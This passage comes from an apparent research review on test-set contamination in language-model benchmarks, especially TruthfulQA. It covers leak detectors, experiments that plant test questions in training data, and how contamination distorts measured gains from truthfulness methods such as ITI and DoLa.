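A successful truthfulness intervention would raise a model's TruthfulQA score, so a gain alone doesn't show contamination. Another contributor nonetheless argued that a model called Marcoroni had to be contaminated because it scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from, a gain the contributor called "simply not possible".

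Later datasets seem to contain much less of TruthfulQA. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 is a widely used set of data and procedures for post-training. *SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) applied it to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, after checking the data for overlap with 17 tests. The overlap with TruthfulQA was 0.61% for the preference data and 1.47% for the instruction data. If these are shares of the test's 817 questions, they correspond to 5 and 12 questions. Even if a model got all 12 wrong before training and right afterwards, its accuracy would rise by only about 1.5 points. That is small beside the published gains of 12 to 33 points, but as large as some of the gains Sun measured on newer models. The estimate also excludes any paraphrased questions that the overlap check missed.

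### Comparing scores before and after a date

When nobody outside the company can search a model's training data, researchers can compare the model's scores on tests from before and after the data was collected. In the best-known example, a study by Li and Flanigan, models did better on the older tests. The study's 12 models date from 2020 to early 2023, and the results are now mostly of historical interest.

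One problem with this comparison is that a 2021 dataset is new to a 2020 model but old to a 2022 model. Results on datasets that are new to a model therefore come disproportionately from earlier, weaker models, which would have done worse anyway. To address this, Li and Flanigan also compared older and newer datasets within each model, and the difference remained statistically significant.

Li and Flanigan's most suggestive result comes from two consecutive versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. From the first to the second, average performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on datasets from 2021 onwards. If OpenAI's additional training had only made the model better at following instructions, performance should have risen on both. Li and Flanigan conclude that the training favoured particular older datasets. The result fits that explanation well, but it doesn't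 show whether OpenAI's data contained the test questions or only similar exercises.

They also compared two direct ways of confirming a leak, searching the fine-tuning data and prompting the model to reproduce task examples, and the two often disagreed. For Alpaca, the search found examples of two tasks that the model did not reproduce when prompted. Vicuna reproduced examples of a news task that the search had missed. Neither method can show that a model is clean. A comparison by date misses few leaks but gives only weak evidence that one occurred.

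Comparisons by date are especially hard to interpret for tests of truthfulness, because a question written after a model's data cutoff may be about a later event that its training data doesn't cover. To avoid this problem, researchers would need new questions about old facts, for example about misconceptions that have been common for decades but that no earlier test included.

A comparison by date can also find no evidence of a leak. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on programming tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for making games. They had published 46 of the tasks without solutions in October 2025 and another 38 with solutions in April 2026. For each pair of older and newer models from the same developer, they measured how much the gap in scores between the two groups of tasks had changed. A more capable model should improve on both groups about equally,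 so a large change in the gap would suggest that one group had leaked.

The average change was +0.7 points for Claude models, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The mean of the four was −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0. Turkel and colleagues found no consistent sign of a leak, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect of several points. They note that the test also cannot detect a leak that both the older and the newer model had been exposed to. Two leaks could also cancel out, because the October tasks had been online for longer, while the April tasks came with their solutions.

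### Practice on a task

A model can also improve on a test without seeing any of its questions, by training on similar ones, just as a student can legitimately prepare for an exam by working through past papers. Li and Flanigan call this task contamination, to distinguish it from a leak of the test questions themselves. Many developers train their models on similar questions deliberately. Alibaba, for example, included GSM8K's official training questions in the data for its Qwen2.5 models but left out those that overlapped heavily with the test questions.

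It seems better to keep practice separate from contamination, because removing leaked questions from the training data fixes contamination but leaves the practice in place. In UltraFeedback, for example, Cui and colleagues included both TruthfulQA and the training questions of FalseQA, a dataset of questions that rest on a false premise. A model trained on a version without the TruthfulQA prompts may still have had thousands of words of practice at rejecting false assumptions, which is close to what TruthfulQA measures.

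Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that training on FalseQA makes a model more truthful, the practice is the intervention being tested, and a gain on TruthfulQA is fair evidence that its effect carries over to other questions. But practice complicates comparisons between old and new baseline models. GPT-J is uncontaminated by TruthfulQA, but it has also had no post-training, and so little practice at answering questions of this kind. If an intervention only teaches a model to give cautious, literal answers to trick questions, GPT-J could improve a lot while a current chat model that learned the same habit in post-training could show no gain, even if neither had ever seen TruthfulQA.

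To tell practice from contamination, researchers could fine-tune the old and new models on the same set of similar questions, excluding TruthfulQA items, and then apply the intervention to both. If the old model's gain shrinks to the size of the new model's, practice explains most of the difference. If a large difference remains, it has some other cause, such as contamination of the newer model or its greater stored knowledge.

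### How far to trust leak detectors

Several methods try to detect a leak from the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a test. One of the more successful is CoDeC, from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It relies on the fact that an example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material. For each item x in a test, the researchers

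1. compute the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of x on its own;
2. put another item from the same test in front of x and compute the average again;
3. subtract the first average from the second, which gives Δ(x).

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning that the example made the model less confident.

Zawalski and colleagues gave Pythia two problems from GSM8K, which it had not been trained on. Placing a problem about tickets to a ball game before one about the number of pupils in a class made Pythia more confident about most of the words in the second problem, because the first showed what such problems look like. When they did the same with two physics abstracts from the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, its confidence fell. Their explanation is that the model has already learned the style, so it gains nothing from the example,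 and the extra text disrupts what it has memorised.

In 99.9% of comparisons on models with known training data, the method gave a higher score to the dataset the model had been trained on than to the one it had not. The three older methods tested did so in 76% to 90% of comparisons. However, most of the datasets used in training were large bodies of text, such as Wikipedia or computer code. A few hundred short questions that appeared in the training data only once or twice are harder to detect.

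Zawalski and colleagues also ran CoDeC on problems from an annual mathematics competition, using six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The median score was 5 to 15 points lower for competitions held after each model's cutoff than for earlier ones. This is better evidence of a leak than a fall in accuracy, since a newer competition could be harder. But the score measures how familiar the problems were to the model, and cannot be used to calculate how much a leak raised the model's accuracy.

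High scores also have other causes. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU, its score rose sharply on MMLU questions it had not seen, so the method responds to training on similar questions as well as to leaked ones. The method failed completely on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because post-training had made it poor at predicting ordinary text. Datasets with very varied items can reach 60% without any leak, which may matter for TruthfulQA because it covers 38 categories. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning, a score below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and anything in between as ambiguous.

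A simpler and very common test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest word for word. Anand tested this method on seven open models, using MATH-500 and 60 recent competition problems, 30 of them newer than any of the models. The results depended heavily on how many words were left to complete. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a loose matching rule flagged 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

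Short endings are often easy to guess. Given 80% of a problem, the models completed 8.6% of the recent competition problems exactly, because many end with a phrase such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, they completed none exactly. Anand recommends giving at most 60% of a question and leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete.

Few TruthfulQA questions are long enough to test whether a model can complete them from memory. Given the first 60 per cent of "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", a model sees "What happens if you crack" and has to supply "your knuckles a lot". A model that gets all four words right may have memorised the question, or it may have predicted them from ordinary English usage.

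The completion test can also miss real contamination. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model on new material, and the resulting model completed only 2.6%. Anand suspects that it kept some of the benefit of having seen the problems but lost the ability to recite them, though the study doesn't prove this. A clean result from this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, especially if the model was built on another one.

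Both papers recommend comparing a suspect model with others on the same questions, which gives old models a second use. Zawalski and colleagues advise including at least one model that cannot have seen the test, such as Pythia. If Pythia and a current model have similar CoDeC scores on TruthfulQA, the scores probably reflect the kind of questions in the test. If the current model's score is much higher, a leak or extensive training on similar questions is more likely. The comparison works best between models of similar size, because larger models tend to get lower CoDeC scores. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, which makes it a poor match for the largest current systems.

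## Experiments that plant test questions in the training data

Comparing scores on older and newer questions can mislead, even with more data, because the questions may also differ in subject and difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by training two copies of a model in the same way, but adding test questions to the training data of only one, and then comparing their scores. Any gap larger than the normal variation between training runs must come from the added questions, because they are the only systematic difference between the copies.

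*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) contrasts planting test questions with the cheaper method of analysing a finished model. In that method, researchers find the test questions that occur in the training data, remove them from the test, and measure how far the score falls. The score may fall for reasons other than contamination. For example, questions that appear often on the web may concern well-known facts, which a model could get right without having seen the questions. Planting questions shows whether seeing them raised the score, but pretraining a large model several times is very expensive. Most researchers therefore use small models, or add the questions while fine-tuning an existing model.

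### Leaks planted in GPT-2

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile. They trained one version on this data alone, a second with the text of every test question added, and a third with the question text, the prompt used in testing and the correct answer added. They trained each version three times to see how much the scores varied by chance.

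| Test | No leak | Question text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?), accuracy | 48.3% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| MMLU (examination questions), accuracy | 22.9% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), word overlap with the right answer | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail (news summaries), word overlap with a reference summary | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

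Leaking the answers helped most on the two tasks that require the model to write text. On SST-2 the answers seem to have lowered scores somewhat, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the added prompts acted as noise for a model that is sensitive to wording. The MMLU scores are all below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably too weak for the leak to matter. Even on SQuAD, OpenAI's own GPT-2 of the same size scored higher, at 15.1, so the planted answers did not make up for a much smaller training set.

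These figures come from adding the test once. When Jiang and colleagues added it up to 20 times, scores on the first three tests rose at first, began to fall at around ten copies, and in some cases ended lower than with no copies. The pattern did not hold for every dataset, and word overlap on the summaries kept rising.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind, with dozens of models and the MATH test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies of the test, and larger models benefited more from the same number. The models became better at predicting the test's text with far fewer copies. According to the fitted trend, a single copy brought the prediction error below the lowest level an uncontaminated model of any size could reach. A model can therefore be very familiar with a test well before the leak has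 much effect on its score.

Singh and colleagues also analyzed seven already trained models and found that larger ones benefited more from contamination. The GPT-2 results therefore probably understate the effect of a leak on a large current model, and they are a better guide to the small, old models researchers use as baselines.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a common argument that a leak did no harm. Developers sort test questions into "clean" and "dirty" by their overlap with the training data, and if the scores are similar they conclude that contamination made little difference. The researchers had planted every SQuAD question, so none was really clean, and the overall score of the model trained with the answers had risen by about a quarter. Yet that model scored 9.9 on the questions labeled clean and 10.2 on those labeled dirty, so developers using this method would have wrongly concluded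 that the leak made little difference.

### Rewritten questions

Developers usually try to remove copies of test questions before training, but their filters detect matching wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model everything it needs to solve it. They searched all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for the open model Olmo 3. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

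To measure the effect of training on test questions, researchers split each of three tests in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of the questions in one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves.

| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen half / unseen half | Rewritten: seen half / unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
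| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on the leaked ones, so memory of particular answers cannot explain the rise. With exact copies of MBPP, nearly all the improvement was on the leaked half, as one would expect from memorisation. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and one way of rewriting them made the model worse. The ZebraLogic figures are also the least reliable, because the original post-training data already contained about half of that test word for word.

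Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They fine-tuned one copy of each of three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another copy with 500 of those examples replaced by four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR test questions. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated copies outscored the clean ones by the following margins.

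| Model | Leaked questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The dose is somewhat artificial. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they took the rate from a programming test. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, which made MuSR material 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on unseen questions arose because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth pass and the tenth.

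The improvement on unseen questions is the practice effect described in the previous section. For Olmo 3, it did not carry over to a different test of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance on that test before and after training, so the comparison could hardly have shown a benefit. The contaminated copy of Qwen3 improved modestly on the same test. Practice carried over more clearly from MBPP, where training on rewritten problems raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

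Using a model older than the test only partly protects against semantic duplicates. The model cannot have been trained on rewritten versions of the test's questions, but it may have been trained on equivalent questions that people wrote independently. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, which is a standard exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for duplicates of TruthfulQA, but people were surely discussing its misconceptions online long before 2021.

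### TruthfulQA prompts in preference training

The most direct experiment on TruthfulQA is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained copies of Tülu 2 13B, a now-old chat model built on Llama 2, on different preference data, using a method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They wanted to compare datasets, not study leaks, but one of their training sets consisted only of the TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback. The scores below are percentages of answers that two trained judges marked as both truthful and informative.

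| Preference data | Examples | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.6% |
| TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7% |
| FalseQA prompts only | 2,339 | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3% |
| StackExchange, larger sample | 500,000 | 67.4% |
| StackExchange, smaller sample | 60,908 | 56.2% |

Training on the test's own questions did not raise the score, which fell by 0.9 points, or about seven questions. A drop that small could easily be chance.

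Cui and colleagues had put every TruthfulQA question into UltraFeedback, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* explains in an appendix footnote that the version behind the 69.3% result had the TruthfulQA prompts removed. The 811 prompts must have come from the original release. The example counts support this, because the six prompt-source subsets add up to 63,966, one fewer than the 63,967 prompts that Cui and colleagues reported. So the model gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, unless the cleaning missed some paraphrases.

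The two StackExchange results show why the first comparison is weak evidence that the leak was harmless. Ivison and colleagues used the same source and training method both times, but the score rose by 10.8 points with 500,000 examples and fell slightly with 60,908. Perhaps 811 examples are too few to change a model much. The 2,339 FalseQA prompts raised the score by 4.2 points, so a small set can have an effect, but that set was almost three times as large as the set of 811. A fair control would have been 811 unrelated prompts. A better test would be to train on all of UltraFeedback with and without the TruthfulQA questions, and repeat each run several times.

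The StackExchange gain also shows that a large rise in a TruthfulQA score does not necessarily indicate contamination. The larger sample was not built from the test, yet it raised scores nearly as much as UltraFeedback did. The models' MMLU scores stayed within a point of the starting model's, so the training did not teach them many new facts. They may have learned to express what they already knew, or to answer in a style that the judges favour, a possibility that a later section discusses.

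### Questions without reference answers

In UltraFeedback, the training text for each prompt consists of other models' answers, not TruthfulQA's reference answers. But the reference answers still influenced the ratings. Cui and colleagues included TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers helped GPT-4 judge whether an answer's expressed confidence was justified. A model trained on these ratings can therefore learn which of two answers agrees better with the reference without seeing the reference. If all the sampled answers repeat a misconception, though, the preferred one is also false.

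Experiments that planted test data on other subjects suggest that models gain little from seeing a question without its answer. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, leaking only the text raised the SQuAD score by 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 points when they leaked the answers too. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for machine translation. Models that had seen only the original sentences of a 2023 test, or only their translations, gained no more on that test than on a fresh one from 2024. Models that had seen the sentences paired with their translations gained more on the leaked test. The fresh test helps separate leakage from real improvement, because good translations are also good training material, and a model that had become better at translating should improve on both tests.

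These results make it less likely that the leaked prompts account for much of the TruthfulQA scores of Zephyr and Notus, the two chat models trained on UltraFeedback. They do not rule it out, because preference pairs contain more information than questions alone and nobody trained a version of either model without the prompts. A leak that includes the reference answers could raise a score much more.

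### Correcting a score by spiking the data

Planted test questions can also help to correct a contaminated score. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers add a few randomly chosen test questions to the training data and record how many copies they add. Because the developers know which questions they planted, they can work out which patterns in the model's probabilities indicate memorisation. They can then estimate the chance that the model has memorised each of the other questions.

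The correction replaces each right or wrong answer with an estimate. Let p be the probability that the question leaked, q the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without a leak, and y the observed result (1 if correct, 0 if not). The question then counts as

pq + (1 − p)y.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, the question has an 80% chance of having leaked, and a clean model would have had a 30% chance of getting it right. The answer then earns 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 points instead of a full point. Wei and colleagues estimate the clean model's chance of success, q, from how well an unrelated model does on the same question.

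Wei and colleagues tested the method on pairs of eight-billion-parameter models from a collection called Hubble. The two models in each pair were trained the same way, except that one model's training data included planted questions from five tests. They drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked, and compared the corrected score with the clean model's score. The table gives the typical error in points.

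| Leaked questions | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy each | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies each | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 64 or 256 copies each | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| 64 or 256 copies, easy questions only | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 or 256 copies, hard questions only | 29.2 | 15.4 |

A single copy of a test question raised the score only a little, so it matters less that the method could barely detect one. Singh and colleagues had concluded that even one occurrence in the training data matters, but their evidence came from models that had already been trained. The controlled comparison therefore seems the better guide to how much one copy raises a score.

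The last two rows matter most for TruthfulQA. Leaking a question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got that question wrong. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to be hard for models, so a leak of it is likely to resemble the hard case, where the distortion is largest and even the corrected score is off by 15 points.

Wei and colleagues found that ten spiked examples were enough to calibrate the estimate of which questions had leaked, though estimating q took several hundred. But the developer has to plant the examples during training, so nobody can apply the method to LLaMA or any other finished model. Wei and colleagues also tested only exact copies. They count any improvement on unseen questions as real ability and deliberately leave it uncorrected, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues treat the same kind of improvement as a distortion of the benchmark.

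### How a leak distorts a gain

These experiments all measure how a leak changes a model's score, but a researcher testing a truthfulness intervention needs to know how a leak changes the gain from the intervention. By the formula given earlier, the measured gain is the average of the gains on unseen and leaked questions, weighted by each group's share of the test.

Suppose a clean model answers 40% of the questions truthfully, and an intervention removes a quarter of its errors. The model gets 60% of the questions wrong, so the true gain is 15 percentage points. Now suppose 30% of the questions leaked into the training data.

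In the first case, the model already gives the memorised answers and is right on 95% of the leaked questions. Removing a quarter of the errors on those questions adds only 1.25 points, so the measured gain is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 1.25, or 10.9 points. In the second case, the model has stored the answers but does not give them, so it starts at 40% on the leaked questions too. The intervention brings out the stored answers and raises the score on those questions to 95%, a gain of 55 points. The measured gain is then 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 55, or 27 points.

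| Illustrative case | Baseline score | Gain on unseen questions | Gain on leaked questions | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 40% | 15 | – | 15 |
| Model already gives memorised answers | 56.5% | 15 | 1.25 | 10.9 |
| Intervention brings out memorised answers | 40% | 15 | 55 | 27 |
| Same, but no effect on unseen questions | 40% | 0 | 55 | 16.5 |

In the last row, a method that does nothing for unfamiliar questions appears to work slightly better than the method in the first row, which does help with them. The baseline score doesn't reveal the contamination, because a clean model would also score 40%. This is most worrying for activation steering, which is designed to bring out information a model has stored but does not output. A low baseline score, such as that of the original LLaMA, therefore does not show that a gain is free of contamination.

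The first kind of distortion is easier to deal with. The contaminated model gets 43.5% of the questions wrong, so a gain of 10.9 points removes a quarter of its errors, the same share as for the clean model. If an intervention removes the same share of errors from leaked and unseen questions, researchers can avoid the distortion by reporting that share instead of the gain in points. They cannot easily check whether the shares are the same without knowing which questions leaked.

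The formula also assumes that the leak doesn't affect unseen questions, which the MuSR results show can be wrong. Suppose that in the first case the leak also raised the baseline on unseen questions from 40% to 50%. The intervention would then add only 12.5 points on those questions, and the measured gain would fall to 9.1 points. Even after dropping the leaked questions from the test, the measured gain would be 12.5 points instead of the true 15.

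No study seems to have measured this effect for truthfulness methods. The closest is a small experiment by Sun, who trained an add-on for a Llama model on material that overlapped with 5%, 15% or 27% of the TruthfulQA questions. Scores on 200 questions fell slightly as overlap increased, from 61.0% to 60.5% to 59.5%, a total difference of three questions. In a separate check on 100 questions, the unmodified model's score varied between 58% and 61% across runs. Sun warns that the figures do not isolate the effect of contamination. The experiment also tested leakage into the add-on's training data, not the baseline model's.

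A researcher could answer the question by applying the same intervention to two matched models, one clean and one trained on planted test questions, and subtracting the clean model's gain from the contaminated model's. Suitable pairs already exist. Chai and colleagues trained one with TruthfulQA questions, and the Hubble models include one with questions from PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, planted in the training data.

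## Truthfulness methods tested on older and smaller models

Without matched clean and contaminated models, the best evidence about truthfulness methods comes from tests on models of different ages. Most of these tests started from LLaMA or a newer model, whose training data could have contained the TruthfulQA questions, and few started from a model released before the benchmark.

### Clean starting models: GPT-3 and GPT-2

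The most detailed results on a clean model are for prompts. The default prompt is a short list of trivia questions with answers. Besides this and the "helpful" prompt, Lin and colleagues tried four alternatives on the largest GPT-3: giving the question with no prompt, presenting it as part of an online chat, presenting it as part of a blog post, and using a "harmful" prompt that imitated a conspiracy theorist. People graded all the answers.

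| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The helpful prompt raised the share of truthful answers by 37.7 points and lowered the share of informative answers by 34.3 points. On the combined score it did worse than no prompt, so it gains 3.2 points or loses 2.0 depending on which of two ordinary starting conditions the researcher uses as the baseline. The chat and blog prompts both scored higher than the helpful prompt on this combined measure, although neither mentions truth.

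The default prompt also started at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had used it when they discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the helpful prompt raised the average truth score by 0.377 on the full test but by 0.311 on the unfiltered questions. Removing the prompt raised it by 0.066 on the full test and 0.031 on the unfiltered questions. About a sixth of the first gain and half of the second therefore seem to come from the filtering. Contamination explains none of it, because GPT-3 is clean for this test.

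The other clean result is negative. Chuang and colleagues, who developed the decoding method DoLa, report that contrasting the layers of a small GPT-2 model did not improve its factual accuracy. A similar method, Autocontrastive Decoding, made GPT-2 models with 125 and 335 million parameters hallucinate more. Chuang and colleagues think the models were too small, because DoLa depends on different layers storing different knowledge. That is plausible, but if they are right, GPT-2 is a poor check on DoLa's results with LLaMA, because DoLa would fail on GPT-2 whether or not contamination inflated those results.

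### Fine-tuned descendants of GPT-3

In early 2022 the test's creators marked a random sample of InstructGPT's answers and found 38% of them truthful and informative. OpenAI's fuller evaluation found about 29% for the best version. The sample may have been unrepresentative, or OpenAI's markers may have been stricter. GPT-3 scored 18.2%, so the gain is between 11 and 20 points, though the lower estimate relies on different people marking the two models.

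WebGPT gave false answers to 25% of the questions, compared with 6% for the human participant. It differs from GPT-3 in several ways. OpenAI trained it on demonstrations of people searching the web, let it search while answering, and used a second model to pick the best of 64 attempts. The score can't show which of these changes helped.

DeepMind's results suggest that search doesn't automatically make a model more truthful. Its Gopher model and GopherCite, a version trained to find and quote web pages, each gave truthful and informative answers to about 22% of the questions. DeepMind had trained GopherCite to give "supported and plausible" answers, and a web page can easily support a popular misconception.

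Outsiders can't confirm that InstructGPT's fine-tuning data contained no TruthfulQA questions. A leak in WebGPT's training seems less likely, because its training questions came mainly from ELI5 and TriviaQA, which are both older than TruthfulQA. But WebGPT's score is reliable only if OpenAI also kept it from reading web pages that reproduce the test.

### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Activation steering methods have been tested mostly on models that could have seen TruthfulQA. The best-known example is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). Li and colleagues developed it after noticing that a classifier reading LLaMA-7B's activations could identify true answers about 40 percentage points more often than the model produced them. They took this as a sign that the model stores information it doesn't use. The comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage, because a classifier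 choosing between "true" and "false" would be right half the time by guessing.

The method has five steps.

1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with each of its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs. Run every pair through the model and record the output x of each attention head at the last piece of the answer.
2. For each head, train a classifier (a "probe") that estimates the probability that the answer is true as sigmoid(w · x), where w is a list of learned weights and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Use four fifths of the data for training and the rest to measure accuracy.
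3. Rank the heads by accuracy and keep the best K. Many heads do no better than chance, and the best one is in the 14th layer.
4. For each of these heads, average the activations for the true answers and for the false answers. The direction θ points from the false average to the true one.
5. Each time the model produces another piece of its answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where σ is the usual spread along θ and α is the strength.

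Li and colleagues settled on shifting 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads (K = 48), each by 15 times its usual spread (α = 15). Because the shift is the same for every question, a developer can build it permanently into the model's parameters, so that it adds no computation when the model runs.

A larger α makes more answers truthful, but it also makes the model say "I have no comment" more often. The combined score therefore rises at first and then falls. To see how much else the intervention disturbs, Li and colleagues tracked two quantities on ordinary web text:

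cross-entropy = average of −log p′(actual next word)

KL divergence = average of Σ p′(w) log[p′(w) / p(w)],

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the intervention, and the sum runs over every possible next word w. Cross-entropy rises if the model becomes worse at predicting normal text. KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the predictions move away from the original ones.

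### ITI on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Each cell in the table below gives the score before and after the intervention. The combined score is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share.

| Model | Combined score | Truthful | MC1 | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3% | 31.6 → 45.1% | 25.7 → 28.8% | 2.16 → 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1% | 32.7 → 66.6% | 27.8 → 31.9% | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
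| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0% | 55.6 → 88.6% | 33.3 → 38.9% | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

Li and colleagues describe Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a rise in truthfulness, but those figures are its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. The truthful share alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The two measures are close because Alpaca almost never declined to answer. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share gives the share of informative answers, which fell only from 99% to 98%. For Vicuna it fell from 93% to 84%, so some of its extra truthfulness came from giving fewer informative answers. Vicuna also lost the most fluency. Its cross-entropy on web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly halves the probability it gives to a typical next word.

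All three models are exposed, so part of each rise could come from partly memorised answers.

The experiment gives good evidence that the added directions caused the rise, because Li and colleagues compared the same model with and without them on the same questions. A general disturbance of the model can't explain the result, since the combined score stayed almost unchanged, at 31.2%, when they pushed LLaMA-7B in random directions. Using a direction taken from the classifiers' weights raised the score to 34.8%, and using the difference between the averages as the direction raised it to 42.3%.

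The same shift applies to every question, so the rise isn't evidence that steering added knowledge. It isn't evidence of greater honesty either, because the direction separates reference answers that people labelled true from those they labelled false, and may partly reflect some other difference between the two sets. The small changes in MC1, the share of questions on which a model gives a true reference answer the highest probability, are another reason for caution. Alpaca's combined score doubled but its MC1 rose by only 4.1 points, so steering changed what Alpaca wrote much more than how it ranked the reference answers.

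Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt is simpler than ITI and worked better on LLaMA-7B. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues let each method use 5% of the test's questions. ITI reached a combined score of 43.5%, prompting reached 49.5%, and the two together reached 51.4%. ITI therefore added about two points when the prompt included the examples, compared with about thirteen when it didn't.

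### DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA

DoLa favours words that gain probability between an early layer and the final one, and it needs no labelled answers. It chooses only among words whose final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the top word's, so that an absurd word isn't chosen merely because its probability was even lower in an early layer. Chuang and colleagues tested it on four LLaMA models, all of which are exposed.

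| LLaMA model | Truthful | Informative | "I have no comment" | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.4 → 42.1% | 96.3 → 98.3% | 2.9 → 0.6% | 26.9 → 40.8% |
| 13 billion | 38.8 → 48.8% | 93.6 → 94.9% | 6.7 → 2.1% | 32.4 → 44.6% |
| 33 billion | 62.5 → 56.4% | 69.0 → 92.4% | 38.1 → 8.2% | 31.7 → 49.1% |
| 65 billion | 50.2 → 54.3% | 84.5 → 94.7% | 19.1 → 4.8% | 34.8 → 49.2% |

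The paper summarises its results as gains of 12 to 17 points, as shown in the last column. The largest gain came with a fall in truthfulness. The 33-billion-parameter model declined to answer 38% of the questions without DoLa and 8% with it. Many of the extra answers were right, so the combined score rose by 17.4 points, but the share of answers free of falsehood fell by 6.1 points. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, the unmodified model had no comment. With DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

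This may well be an improvement for someone who wants answers, but the 17-point gain in truthfulness does not mean that this model made fewer false statements. The two smaller models did make fewer, as the method raised their truthful share by 10 to 12 points with little change in how often they declined to answer.

When Chuang and colleagues picked the early layer at random, the model did worse than with ordinary decoding. This control supports the causal claim, as one did for ITI.

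### One protocol across Llama generations

Comparing gains from different papers is risky because their baseline scores differ. Li and colleagues measured a combined score of 30.5% for the unmodified LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues measured 26.9%, and Meta reported 29%. Chuang and colleagues also copied ITI's 43.5% result into their table beside their lower baseline, which makes ITI's gain look like 16.6 points instead of 13.0.

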